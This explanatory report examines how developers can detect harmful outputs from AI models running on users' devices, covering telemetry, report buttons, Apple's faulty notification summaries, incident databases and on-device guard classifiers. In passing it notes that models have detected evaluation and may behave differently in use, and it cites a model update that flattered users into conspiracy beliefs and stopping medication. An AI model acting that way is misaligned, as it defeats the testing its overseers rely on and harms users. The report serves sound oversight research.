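# Detecting harmful model behavior after deployment when inference runs on user devices

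## What can a developer still see when a model runs on the user's own device?

On-device inference means running an AI model on the user's own phone, computer or other hardware, so prompts and outputs need not reach a server. With a hosted model, the user's text goes to a data center, the model runs there, and the answer comes back. The company hosting the model can log every exchange and search past conversations when a new kind of problem emerges. It can also run the log through a harm classifier, a program (often a small model) that labels an input or output as harmful or not. With on-device inference, the developer ships a file of parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, and learns nothing about how the model is used unless someone builds a channel to send that information back.

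Monitoring hosted models has limits too. Anthropic's Clio finds aggregate patterns in conversations with the company's hosted models, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that Clio cannot determine what a user intended by a request. The developer of a hosted model does at least have the conversation to examine.

On-device models are now ordinary consumer software. Gemini Nano, Google's model for Android, was available on over 140 million devices in April 2026 (McCullough, 2026, *Gemma 4*). The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, reaches far fewer people, and only seven phone models supported it at the end of August (Keverenge, 2026, *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*). Apple's 2026 family includes two on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time.

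Google also publishes Gemma, a family of open-weight models, which means anyone can download and run them and modify their parameters. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*, reported that one of them needs only an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory. The Next Web (2026) reported a total of more than 400 million Gemma downloads and over 100,000 community-made variants. Downloads are a poor measure of use because an automated system can fetch the same file a thousand times, and one downloaded copy can be installed on every laptop in an office.

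People want local models largely for privacy, but that same privacy prevents the developer from seeing how the model behaves. *MindGap* (2026), a proposal for a phone-based model to support people with post-traumatic stress disorder, keeps all session data on the phone because a cloud-based system would face a heavy compliance burden in clinical and military settings. If the model handled a flashback badly, no clinician or developer would see it.

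### Three ways a model gets onto a device

Who could learn of a harmful output, and who could do anything about it, depends on how the model got there.

In a vendor-managed feature, one company makes both the model and the system or app around it. Android's scam detection and its summaries of voice recordings, for example, run on AICore, the system service that manages Gemini Nano. The company fully controls updates. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, the service installs new model versions in the background and keeps the old one for up to three days so that the phone can revert if the new version runs into an error. "Error" presumably means a technical fault, so a fluent summary that reverses the meaning of a recording would not trigger a reversion. The company is also the only likely recipient of data, but Google states that sensitive information never goes to the cloud or to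 Google. The company can therefore replace a bad model remotely but may have no way to find out that the model is bad.

A platform model also comes from the maker of the operating system, but other companies' apps call it. Apple's Foundation Models framework gives app developers direct access to Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters (Apple, 2025). The app developer writes the instructions and can attach tools for the model to call. The developer can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a specific task. Apple controls the base model, and developers must retrain their adapters for each new version. On Android, AICore likewise distributes and updates the model for every app that uses it.

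Google states that AICore keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing them and has no direct internet access. This doesn't stop the calling app from storing the conversation, as AI Engineer (2026) noted in its write-up of a talk by Google DeepMind staff. A small app developer may therefore have the transcript while the company able to fix the model does not. On its *Foundation Models* forum page, Apple asks app developers to attach the session transcript when they report a problem, and explains that without it Apple cannot work out what the model did and can hardly act.

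With offline open weights, a user downloads the parameters and runs them in software they choose, perhaps with the network off. Only the user controls updates, so old copies of Gemma will keep working even if Google publishes a better version. The maker of the software that runs the model might collect some data, but the model can run without sending data to anyone. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

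The same weights can be used in more than one of these situations. Gemma 4 is open, and McCullough describes it as the base model for Gemini Nano 4. Outsiders can therefore study a model closely related to the one on the phone, though Google's changes for mobile hardware may have altered how the phone version behaves.

### What leaves the device anyway

In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) argue that local inference determines only where the computation happens. Telemetry, updates and fallback to a server are separate paths, and each needs its own check. Their examples include Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that saves searchable snapshots of the screen. Microsoft states that it stores and analyzes the snapshots without the cloud, but web-metadata requests, feedback screenshots and diagnostics each use a separate route. Chung and Badhe, who both work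 at Google, also examined Apple's and Google's on-device model interfaces and Apple's private server system. They could not establish from public documents how fully any of the four products controls and discloses its tool calls and remote routes. Because they read documentation and did not test devices, their findings show a gap in the public evidence but do not show that data leaks.

Telemetry is data that software sends back to its maker about how it is working, typically crash counts, response times and battery use. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022), Google's design paper for the protected part of Android that handles sensitive features, gives performance and stability metrics as examples of non-identifiable data. The design sends all traffic to outside servers through one open-source component. Opt-in telemetry comes only from users who have switched collection on. A button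 for reporting a bad answer covers even less, because the user decides each time whether to send a report.

Ordinary telemetry detects harm poorly because a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its safety gets worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as silent failure. For example, a model can tell someone to double a dose of medicine without crashing.

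Running a model on a server doesn't always produce a log either. For its most demanding features, Apple uses Private Cloud Compute, a server system that, according to Apple, never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. Monitoring a model there is therefore much like monitoring one on a phone. On-device and server inference are also getting harder to separate within a single app. *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (Hornberger and Li, 2026) explains that Apple's framework now also works with Private Cloud Compute and models from other makers.

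### What counts as harmful behavior

The most familiar kind of harmful behavior is false statements, as when Apple's notification summaries garbled news headlines. Other kinds include biased outputs, dangerous advice and harmful actions by agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Agents can now work without a connection. Google's offline features for the Pixel 10 include smart-home control and commands to the phone itself, according to Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*. Naveed and colleagues warn that a monitor that reads only an agent's last response can miss an unsafe action the agent took to reach a correct answer.

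Developers are more likely to hear about a safety feature's false alarms than its misses. If the scam detector flags a genuine message from a user's bank, the user sees the warning and may complain. If it misses a scam, the user sees no warning, finds out when the money is gone, and then probably calls the bank rather than the phone's maker.

All of these are model failures, in which the user wanted something legitimate and got something harmful. In deliberate misuse, the user wants the harmful output. Rao and colleagues separate the two, with one category of monitoring for whether a system still works as intended and another for attacks and misuse. For on-device models, this distinction determines which detection methods could work, because a user misled by a model has some reason to report it, while someone who has fine-tuned an open-weight model to produce child sexual abuse material,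 an example from the same workshops, will make sure that no report is sent.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Even thorough testing before release does not remove the need to detect harmful behavior after deployment. The fullest official account of why is NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. It draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers. It collects expert views and published findings but does not measure how often monitoring fails.

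It gives several reasons not to rely on tests. Developers mostly test in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the range of real interactions. A model can give different outputs to the same input, so one run without harmful output is weak evidence that the model is safe. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in use. Platform models are also difficult to test because apps add their own instructions and adapters, and Apple cannot test its model with those of an app that nobody has written yet.

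Even if a model passes every test, it could still produce many harmful outputs across a large number of devices. Suppose a developer draws *n* test prompts at random from real use and sees no harmful output. The highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be about 3 in 10,000. If 140 million devices each made one request a day, that would be up to about 42,000 harmful outputs daily. Even this bound assumes a random sample of real use, which a developer without logs does not have.

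The tools for gathering field evidence are largely unproven. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, Naveed and colleagues found that 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had offline or controlled tests, and only nine were evaluated in live production.

### From a harm to a response

Any method for detecting harm in the field depends on the same five steps: the harm occurs, someone or something recognizes it, a signal leaves the device, someone combines that signal with others, and someone acts. An earlier review, summarized by Naveed and colleagues, divides the work into define, measure, assess, act and control. That division suits a company that can already see its system running. On a user's phone, measuring is the hard part, and it covers the middle three of the five steps.

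Because losses at each step multiply, a developer can expect *N* × *p* × *r* × *s* signals of a harm, where *N* is the number of devices, *p* is the base rate (how common the harm really is among them), *r* is the chance that someone recognizes the harm, and *s* is the chance that a recognized harm leads to a signal. With 140 million devices and a harm that, purely for illustration, affects one in 100,000, there would be 1,400 cases. If one affected user in ten notices and one in fifty of those sends a report, the developer receives about three reports, which are easy to mistake for noise. A hosted provider whose classifier caught half of the same cases would detect 700.

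NIST AI 800-4 documents problems throughout this chain. Recognizing harmful behavior requires labels for what the right output would have been, and after deployment these are often late, expensive or missing. Pop-up surveys go unanswered, or only unhappy people answer them. Participants thought that developers should make more use of telemetry, but they also worried about invading users' privacy. They also wanted to know whether a system's users were children or doctors, since that changes the stakes, but a privacy-minded design withholds this kind of detail.

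Anyone combining these signals needs to be careful about devices that send nothing. Chung and Badhe propose a minimal event record for groups of managed devices, which would let an analyst compare one software build with the next without collecting messages or screenshots. Under their scheme, devices that send nothing are reported as missing, never as safe. They have not yet tested the scheme on real devices, but this rule is sound for any of these methods.

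One of the NIST participants asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The maker of a vendor-managed feature can ship a new model. With a platform model, the app's developer can rewrite the instructions or withdraw the feature, but only Apple or Google can fix a fault in the base model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a warning and a corrected version, but people running the old version may not see either.

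## What do users' reports and complaints reveal, and what do they miss?

The simplest way for a developer to learn about a harmful output on someone's phone is opt-in reporting, which relies on the user to press a button.

### From a button to a fix

Apple calls its version Report a Concern. The user taps the button beside the output, or holds a finger on a Siri response until the button appears, and picks a category for the problem. They can add an explanation and attach photos, messages or emails, then review everything and remove items before sending. The phone adds its device model, operating system version and language, and in some cases the version of the AI model involved.

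Apple lets users report a response only while it is on the screen. This rule works poorly for false statements, because people often discover the error later. By then, someone who read a wrong notification summary has probably dismissed it. Apple's support staff can't help much either, because they cannot see the prompt, the response or the report.

According to Apple's *Report a Concern & Privacy* (2025), most reports carry a random identifier that Apple does not link to the user's account, but reports about certain beta features include the account. Apple may store a report in a form associated with the user for up to a year, and may train models on it. Few people lose privacy this way, but those who do can lose a lot. If the faulty output was a summary of a friend's message, the report may also give Apple the friend's words, even though the friend did not choose to send it.

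Apple doesn't explain on either page who sorts the reports or how it merges duplicates. Roughly, any company in its position has to group reports by feature, model version and type of fault, and look for outputs that went wrong in the same way. It should merge different people's reports of the same fault into one case but keep the count, because a second person's report is evidence that the fault is widespread, while a repeat report of the same output from the same person adds nothing. Apple doesn't specify whether a second report from the same phone carries the same random identifier. If it doesn't, Apple may struggle to tell repeat reports from those of different people.

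An engineer then tries to reproduce the fault with the original input and the same model version. If the fault recurs, the developer might give the model new instructions, train it further, add a filter or withdraw the feature. The engineer can also add the input to the tests for the next version.

Reports about other companies' apps that use Apple's model require an extra step. Apple's *logFeedbackAttachment(sentiment:issues:desiredOutput:)* documents a function that packages a session's transcript with a rating, a category and explanation for each problem and, optionally, the output that the model should have produced. The app's developer saves the package as a file and submits it through Feedback Assistant, Apple's tool for bug reports. Apple gets the transcript it needs to investigate only if the user tells the developer about the problem and the developer reports it to Apple.

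### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's notification summaries, which condense several alerts into one on the lock screen, are probably the best-documented failure of an on-device feature. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) understood that Apple's 3-billion-parameter model generated them on the phone. AppleInsider noted in January 2025 that Apple does not actively monitor what users see on their devices, which made the errors harder to fix.

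On 21 November 2024, the feature combined three New York Times alerts into one that included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The article reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Ken Schwencke, a journalist at ProPublica, pointed out the mistake on the social network Bluesky.

About three weeks later, in the week Apple's AI features launched in the UK, a summary of BBC alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple and published a story about the error. The other two items in the summary, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate, so a reader had little reason to doubt the first.

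On 3 January 2025 the BBC complained again. One summary had named Luke Littler as the winner of a darts championship before the final, and another said that the "Brazilian tennis player Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the story was probably about a different player. Apple first responded formally on 6 January, more than three weeks after the first complaint. According to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*, the company promised clearer labels and encouraged users to "report a concern" about any unexpected summary. Another faulty New York Times summary apparently appeared the same day, and the Washington Post's technology columnist then reported a faulty summary of a Post alert.

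On 16 January Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in test versions of its software. It kept summaries for other apps but displayed them in italics, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported.

The news summaries came back in a test version that July, and Apple said it had improved them. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) described a choice by app category, italics and a label on each AI summary. Miller's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* also described an option to report concerns and a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." The feature then returned for everyone in iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*. Reporters Without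 Borders had already objected that Apple's earlier plan for labels left users to check whether the information was true, and the same objection applies to the red warning.

According to public accounts, screenshots and the BBC's complaints got the feature suspended. The BBC had the original headlines and a strong reason to complain, because the false ones appeared under its logo. Whether Report a Concern played any part is unknown. In December the BBC noted that Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received. Apple may have had thousands, along with internal test results, and may have been considering a suspension before the BBC's first story. The suspension came eight weeks after the Netanyahu summary, but outsiders can't tell how much of that time Apple was unaware of the problem and how much it spent deciding what to do.

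People also complained about bad summaries of emails and text messages, but Apple did not suspend those summaries. When the feature garbles a personal message, no publisher complains, and nobody outside the conversation can compare the summary with the original.

### Forty reports from 10,000 harmed people

A report button can miss most harms because users have to notice a harm and then choose to report it, and some are lost at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that a feature harms one in 1,000 of its 10 million users, or 10,000 people. If 20 percent of them notice and 2 percent of those who notice send a report, the company receives 40 reports and hears from 0.4 percent of the people it harmed.

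This also limits how rare a harm the company can detect through the button. If each harmed person independently has a 0.4 percent chance of sending a report, about 750 people must be harmed before the company has a 95 percent chance of receiving even one. A harm that affects one user in 100,000, or 100 people in this example, would produce no reports about two times in three. If the company only investigates after ten similar reports, about 2,500 people will, on average, have been harmed by then.

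The company can't infer the rate of harm from 40 reports. It would also receive 40 if the feature harmed only 1,000 people, half of them noticed, and 8 percent of those reported it. The true rate in this second case is ten times lower. Reports can also be false, whether by mistake or on purpose. If one in 100,000 unharmed users mistakenly complains about a correct output, the company gets about 100 more reports, which outnumber the 40 real ones.

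Trends in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report, how much they use the system and how often each use causes harm. When Apple asked for reports during a week of bad headlines, it probably received more of them, whether or not the model had become worse.

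Reports can sometimes support a comparison between groups of users. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, define a report-to-incidence ratio, which is the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. Write this ratio as ρ for all users and ρ_G for a group G. Then:

relative risk of G = (G's share of reports ÷ G's share of users) ÷ (ρ_G ÷ ρ)

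Suppose people who use their phones in Spanish make up 10 percent of users but send 17.5 percent of reports, or 1.75 times their share. If the company assumes that they send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful incident as the average user, then they suffer the harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often. Apple records the device's language with each report, so it could run this kind of test. On real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that researchers had originally needed.

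Estimating the absolute rate of harm in a group requires stronger assumptions. Let *k* be the group's overrepresentation among reports. Let *t* and *f* be the rates at which harmed and unharmed members of the group report, each divided by the average reporting rate of all users. The share of the group that was harmed is then (*k* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*). If *k* = 1.5, *t* = 2 and *f* = 1, half the group was harmed. If *t* is 6 instead, the share falls to 10 percent. The company can't determine *t* from the reports alone.

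### How much goes unreported in medicine

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades, and researchers have measured how many cases those reports miss. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with reactions found through intensive data collection. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. Among studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85 percent.

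Medical evidence suggests that underreporting varies too much for a developer to correct for a 94 percent loss by multiplying its reports by about 17. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study in which 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national program. At one Australian center, staff had reported 71.6 percent of severe skin reactions. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British reports with hospital admissions for 20 types of reaction and found ratios ranging from 0 to 130 percent.

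Reporting also changes over time. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a German study of 20,854 reports, lists media attention, the newness of a drug and changes in the law as possible influences, and concludes that nobody can separate their effects. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* says that reports to the EU's database increased after European rules changed in 2012, apparently mainly because of non-serious reports from people who aren't health professionals.

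As with drug side effects, voluntary reports of AI harm miss most cases, and no fixed multiplier corrects for this. The medical evidence doesn't show what share of AI harm goes unreported. Much of it concerns doctors and nurses, and García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), citing their earlier review in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that knowledge and attitudes strongly affect whether these professionals report. Phone users have no training in recognizing a model's errors, which should make reporting worse, but pressing a button takes less effort than filling in a medical form. The most important difference is that medical researchers could check reports against hospital records. On-device inference has no equivalent record, so a developer can't easily measure how much harm the reports miss.

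### What a report contains that a count lacks

The content of a report can still be very valuable. A count of 40 summaries marked inaccurate doesn't show what went wrong, but one report with the original message attached might show that the model dropped the word "not" from a doctor's instructions, and an engineer can start work on that immediately.

Reports can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Public complaints mattered in this case even though ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers rather than on users' devices. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use the case to argue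 that developers should include users' experiences when they evaluate deployed models.

However, this fault was easy to notice and often funny, which helped the posts spread. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts didn't lead to as quick a fix. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that the problem was harder to solve and that a collection of personal stories looked less like a pattern than many similar posts did.

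Dai, Raji and colleagues therefore want someone to analyze reports together as they arrive. Their main example is VAERS, the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analyzing them together. A company that resolves AI reports one at a time could miss a cause that several of them share.

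### Incident databases

Complaints that reach the press can end up in a public database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 861* combines nine press reports about Apple's summaries into one incident, covering both the Mangione and Netanyahu errors. If later cases involve the same system, causes and harms, the database's editors group them as "variants" of the first. This suits a catalog of different failures, but the entry counts as one incident no matter how many phones displayed a false headline.

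Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The gap is partly due to how the two work. People submit articles to the database, and human editors review them. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news coverage in four-day windows, so it may record a second incident if a newspaper returns to a story a week later.

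An entry can also represent far more than one case. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for incidents in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few entries each covered many people.

A harm reaches a database only if it is detectable and someone recognizes it as an AI failure, records it and reports it. The database's maintainers must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. With on-device inference, the only record is often a screenshot, so a user who doesn't take one may have nothing to report.

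The incidents that get recorded are unrepresentative. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event for anyone to report. None of its incidents included a child's own account. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention pushes the number of recorded incidents up, while each incident becomes less likely to get coverage as AI use becomes routine, so a falling count could reflect less media interest rather than fewer incidents.

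### Structured flaw reports

Researchers have also tried to improve the reports themselves so that developers can act before a failure makes the news. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper led by Shayne Longpre, surveyed the legal and policy background and offered a sample process for disclosing flaws. Its successor, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), presents a working tool and draws on a comparison of 12 existing reporting systems and consultations with 49 experts. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Most had a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or for how the user had accessed it, which developers need to reproduce a fault. There was little evidence that AI companies share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

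FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the person fills in only the fields that fit the case, with six required and up to 30 in total. The tool then produces a report that other software can read, which the person can download or send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

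This could help with platform models, where the app's developer and the model's maker both need to know about a fault. The tool might not increase the number of reports, though. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions but left the effect on reporting rates to future work. Using the tool also takes more effort than pressing a button, so it probably suits researchers better than someone who has just received a bad summary.

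For open-weight models run offline, a form like this may be the only direct route back to the developer, since the software running the model doesn't have to include a report button. But it is hard to work out whom to tell. If one of the 100,000 community-made variants of Gemma gives dangerous medical advice, the fault could come from Google's original training, from the person who modified the model or from the software running it. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through fine-tuning as another problem for future work.

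## How can a device recognise a harmful output by itself?

A report button works only if the user notices the harm. Software can count harmful outputs without the user's help, but each output must first be labeled harmful or harmless. The label could come from a small harm classifier on the phone, user behavior such as pressing Undo, or a larger model that judges the output off the phone.

### Small classifiers on the phone

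A device can check outputs with a classifier, often called a guard model, that takes in part of a conversation and returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The guard model has to share the phone's memory and battery with the model it checks. Meta showed that this was feasible in *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024), which describes a guard model shrunk to 440 MB, partly by cutting its output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to the 20 that a verdict needs. On an Android phone, it began producing its verdict within 2.5 seconds. In Meta's internal test, it wrongly flagged 8.4 percent of harmless English examples and between 7.2 and 13.5 percent in eight other languages. Meta also warned that some categories, such as defamation and elections, may require up-to-date facts that the model lacks.

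Guard models can be far smaller than that. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier with only 15 million parameters to decide whether a model should answer a prompt. The classifier took about 135 milliseconds on average across three phones. According to an earlier version of the paper (Nakka, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote the training data, with 20 prompts that it could answer and 20 that it couldn't for each of 61 kinds of harm. On this dataset, the classifier had a false-positive rate of 2.92 percent and a false-negative rate of 1.61 percent. When it screened prompts for seven small models, it cut unsafe responses by at least 87 percent on average.

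LiteLMGuard's headline filtering accuracy of 94 percent comes from two sets of harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how often the guard would block a harmless one. The guard also never checks the model's output, which is a bigger problem for detecting model failures. If someone asks for a summary of a doctor's letter and the summary gets the dose wrong, the guard misses the error because it only checked the prompt, which was harmless.

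*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested LeanGuard, a guard with 395 million parameters that checks responses as well as requests. It gives separate verdicts on whether the request was harmful, whether the model complied and whether the response was harmful. Na compared it with GuardReasoner, a guard with 1.24 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Both were trained on the same 127,465 examples. They scored about the same on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed harms and false alarms (82.9 and 82.05), but LeanGuard needed roughly a hundredth of the computation.

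The results were much worse when Na set each guard's threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of harmless cases. LeanGuard caught 44.8 percent of the harmful cases, and GuardReasoner caught 10.1 percent. A developer who saw only the F1 scores would probably not expect either guard to miss more than half of the harmful cases.

Agents are harder to check because the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked for. Sending money is fine if the user requested it, but not if the instruction came from an advertisement on the screen. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) trains a guard model with 2 billion parameters to judge each action before a phone agent carries it out. The guard keeps a record of what the user has authorized and what the agent has done so far.

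The benchmark has 210 harmful sequences of actions, each paired with a harmless version in which the user had authorized the same operations. The guard recognized and blocked 76.2 percent of the steps that would have done the harm and let 20.3 percent through. It also interrupted 15.7 percent of the harmless sequences. In a separate experiment, removing the running record raised the share of harmless sequences interrupted from 20.5 to 35.7 percent. A compressed variant took a median of 4.7 seconds per action on phone hardware and needed 3.67 GiB of memory, which is a lot for a check that runs in the background.

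According to *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), pairing a model with a separate guard roughly doubles the computation, while the paper's distilled alternative adds less than 10 percent. A developer who only wants to count harmful outputs could also reduce computation by having the phone check one output in fifty overnight while it charges. The phone would then have to store those outputs for a few hours, which would conflict with AICore's policy of keeping none.

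For some features, a phone might detect trouble without labeling any output. A scam detector, for example, only has to choose between "scam" and "not scam". *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this kind of classifier. It samples many slightly different versions of the model's last layer, measures how much their answers disagree with the original's, and raises an alarm when disagreement on new inputs is unusually strong. The researchers consider the check light enough for small devices, but they tested it on medical data and images with fixed categories, so it doesn't transfer directly to open-ended text.

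### What the user does next

The easiest signal to collect is what the user does with the output. If the phone rewrites an email and the user immediately presses Undo, something was probably wrong with the rewrite. The phone could also record when someone heavily edits a suggested reply, or dismisses a summary and opens the original message. It needs only a counter for each kind of event, without a second model or a copy of the text.

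These actions are signs of dissatisfaction, which only partly overlaps with harm. People undo rewrites because the tone is too formal, and they dismiss notifications because they are busy. Suppose users undo half of all harmful rewrites and 5 percent of harmless ones. If one rewrite in 10,000 is harmful, only about one undo in 1,000 is a response to harm.

Counters of user actions such as undos miss errors that users don't notice. Someone who believed the false notification that Luigi Mangione had shot himself would have swiped it away like any other. Deliberate misuse even looks like satisfaction, because a user who wanted dangerous instructions will keep them. The counters are still useful for comparing versions. If the undo rate jumps from 5 to 8 percent the day after an update, engineers have a reason to investigate, although the new version may just be wordier.

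### A larger model as judge

A larger model usually judges better, but if it runs in the cloud, the device has to send it the text. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in the cloud, caught 95.5 percent of the harmful steps and interrupted 7.6 percent of the harmless sequences. Size explains only part of the gap between Gemini and the phone's guard. Gemini also had longer instructions, with rules for specific apps, and it had written the explanations and verdicts that the guard learned from.

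Gemini took a median of 5.1 seconds, about as long as the guard on the phone, so its main drawback is privacy. A cloud judge for a phone agent receives every screen, including payments, messages and medical records, which removes much of the reason to run the agent locally. Running the judge in a sealed server, whose operator is not supposed to be able to read the data, would reduce the privacy risk.

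Even an excellent judge can't recognise a false summary without the original message, so the phone would have to send both the summary and the message. The judge also can't check advice against facts that only the user knows, such as an allergy they haven't mentioned in the conversation.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a model produces a million outputs and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity flags 90 of those 100. If it also flags 1 percent of the harmless outputs, it adds 9,999 false alarms. In total it flags 10,089 outputs, about 1 percent of all outputs, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged outputs are harmful.

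The 90 percent sensitivity in this example is generous. With the sensitivity that Na measured for LeanGuard at the same false-positive rate, only about 1 flag in 220 would be real. For half of the flags to be real, even the classifier with 90 percent sensitivity would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless output in 11,000.

The obvious response is to raise the threshold, but that also lets more harm through, which is why LeanGuard missed over half of it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, applies a threshold to another model's verdict to decide when to raise an alarm, and uses a statistical method to choose one that keeps risk under control. This simple design was competitive with more complicated monitors on mathematical reasoning and deliberate attacks.

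A developer who can't trust individual flags might still hope to estimate the overall rate of harm. The flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the classifier passes, which is 99 percent here. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

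Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the example, (0.010089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0001, which is the true rate. The catch is that the developer has to know the false-positive rate almost perfectly. The true value here is 1 percent, and small errors in it have large effects:

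| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated harmful outputs per 10,000 (true value: 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 12.2 |
| 0.99% | 2.1 |
| 1.00% | 1.0 |
| 1.01% | −0.1 |
| 1.10% | −10.2 |

If the assumed rate is 0.1 percentage points too low, the harm looks 12 times as common as it is. If the assumed rate is too high by the same amount, the estimate is an impossible negative number.

This also happens with real data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to recommendations of items that might not exist in a catalog. On one dataset, the specificity was estimated from only three labeled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier that correctly passed 91 of 94 negative examples, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2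 percent of cases. That is reasonable for common problems, but 94 examples are too few to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero.

A variance formula from Lee and colleagues shows how many labels the correction needs. When harm is rare and the number of outputs is huge, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate *f*. If people have labeled *m* harmless outputs, the standard error is roughly:

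√(*f* × (1 − *f*) ÷ *m*) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 10,000 labels, the 95 percent margin of error in the example is about 22 per 10,000, far larger than the true rate of 1 per 10,000. Reducing the margin to 1 per 10,000 would take about five million labels. The method is much more practical for common faults. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge gave a positive verdict on 30 percent of cases, and about 200 labels were enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

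### Changes over time

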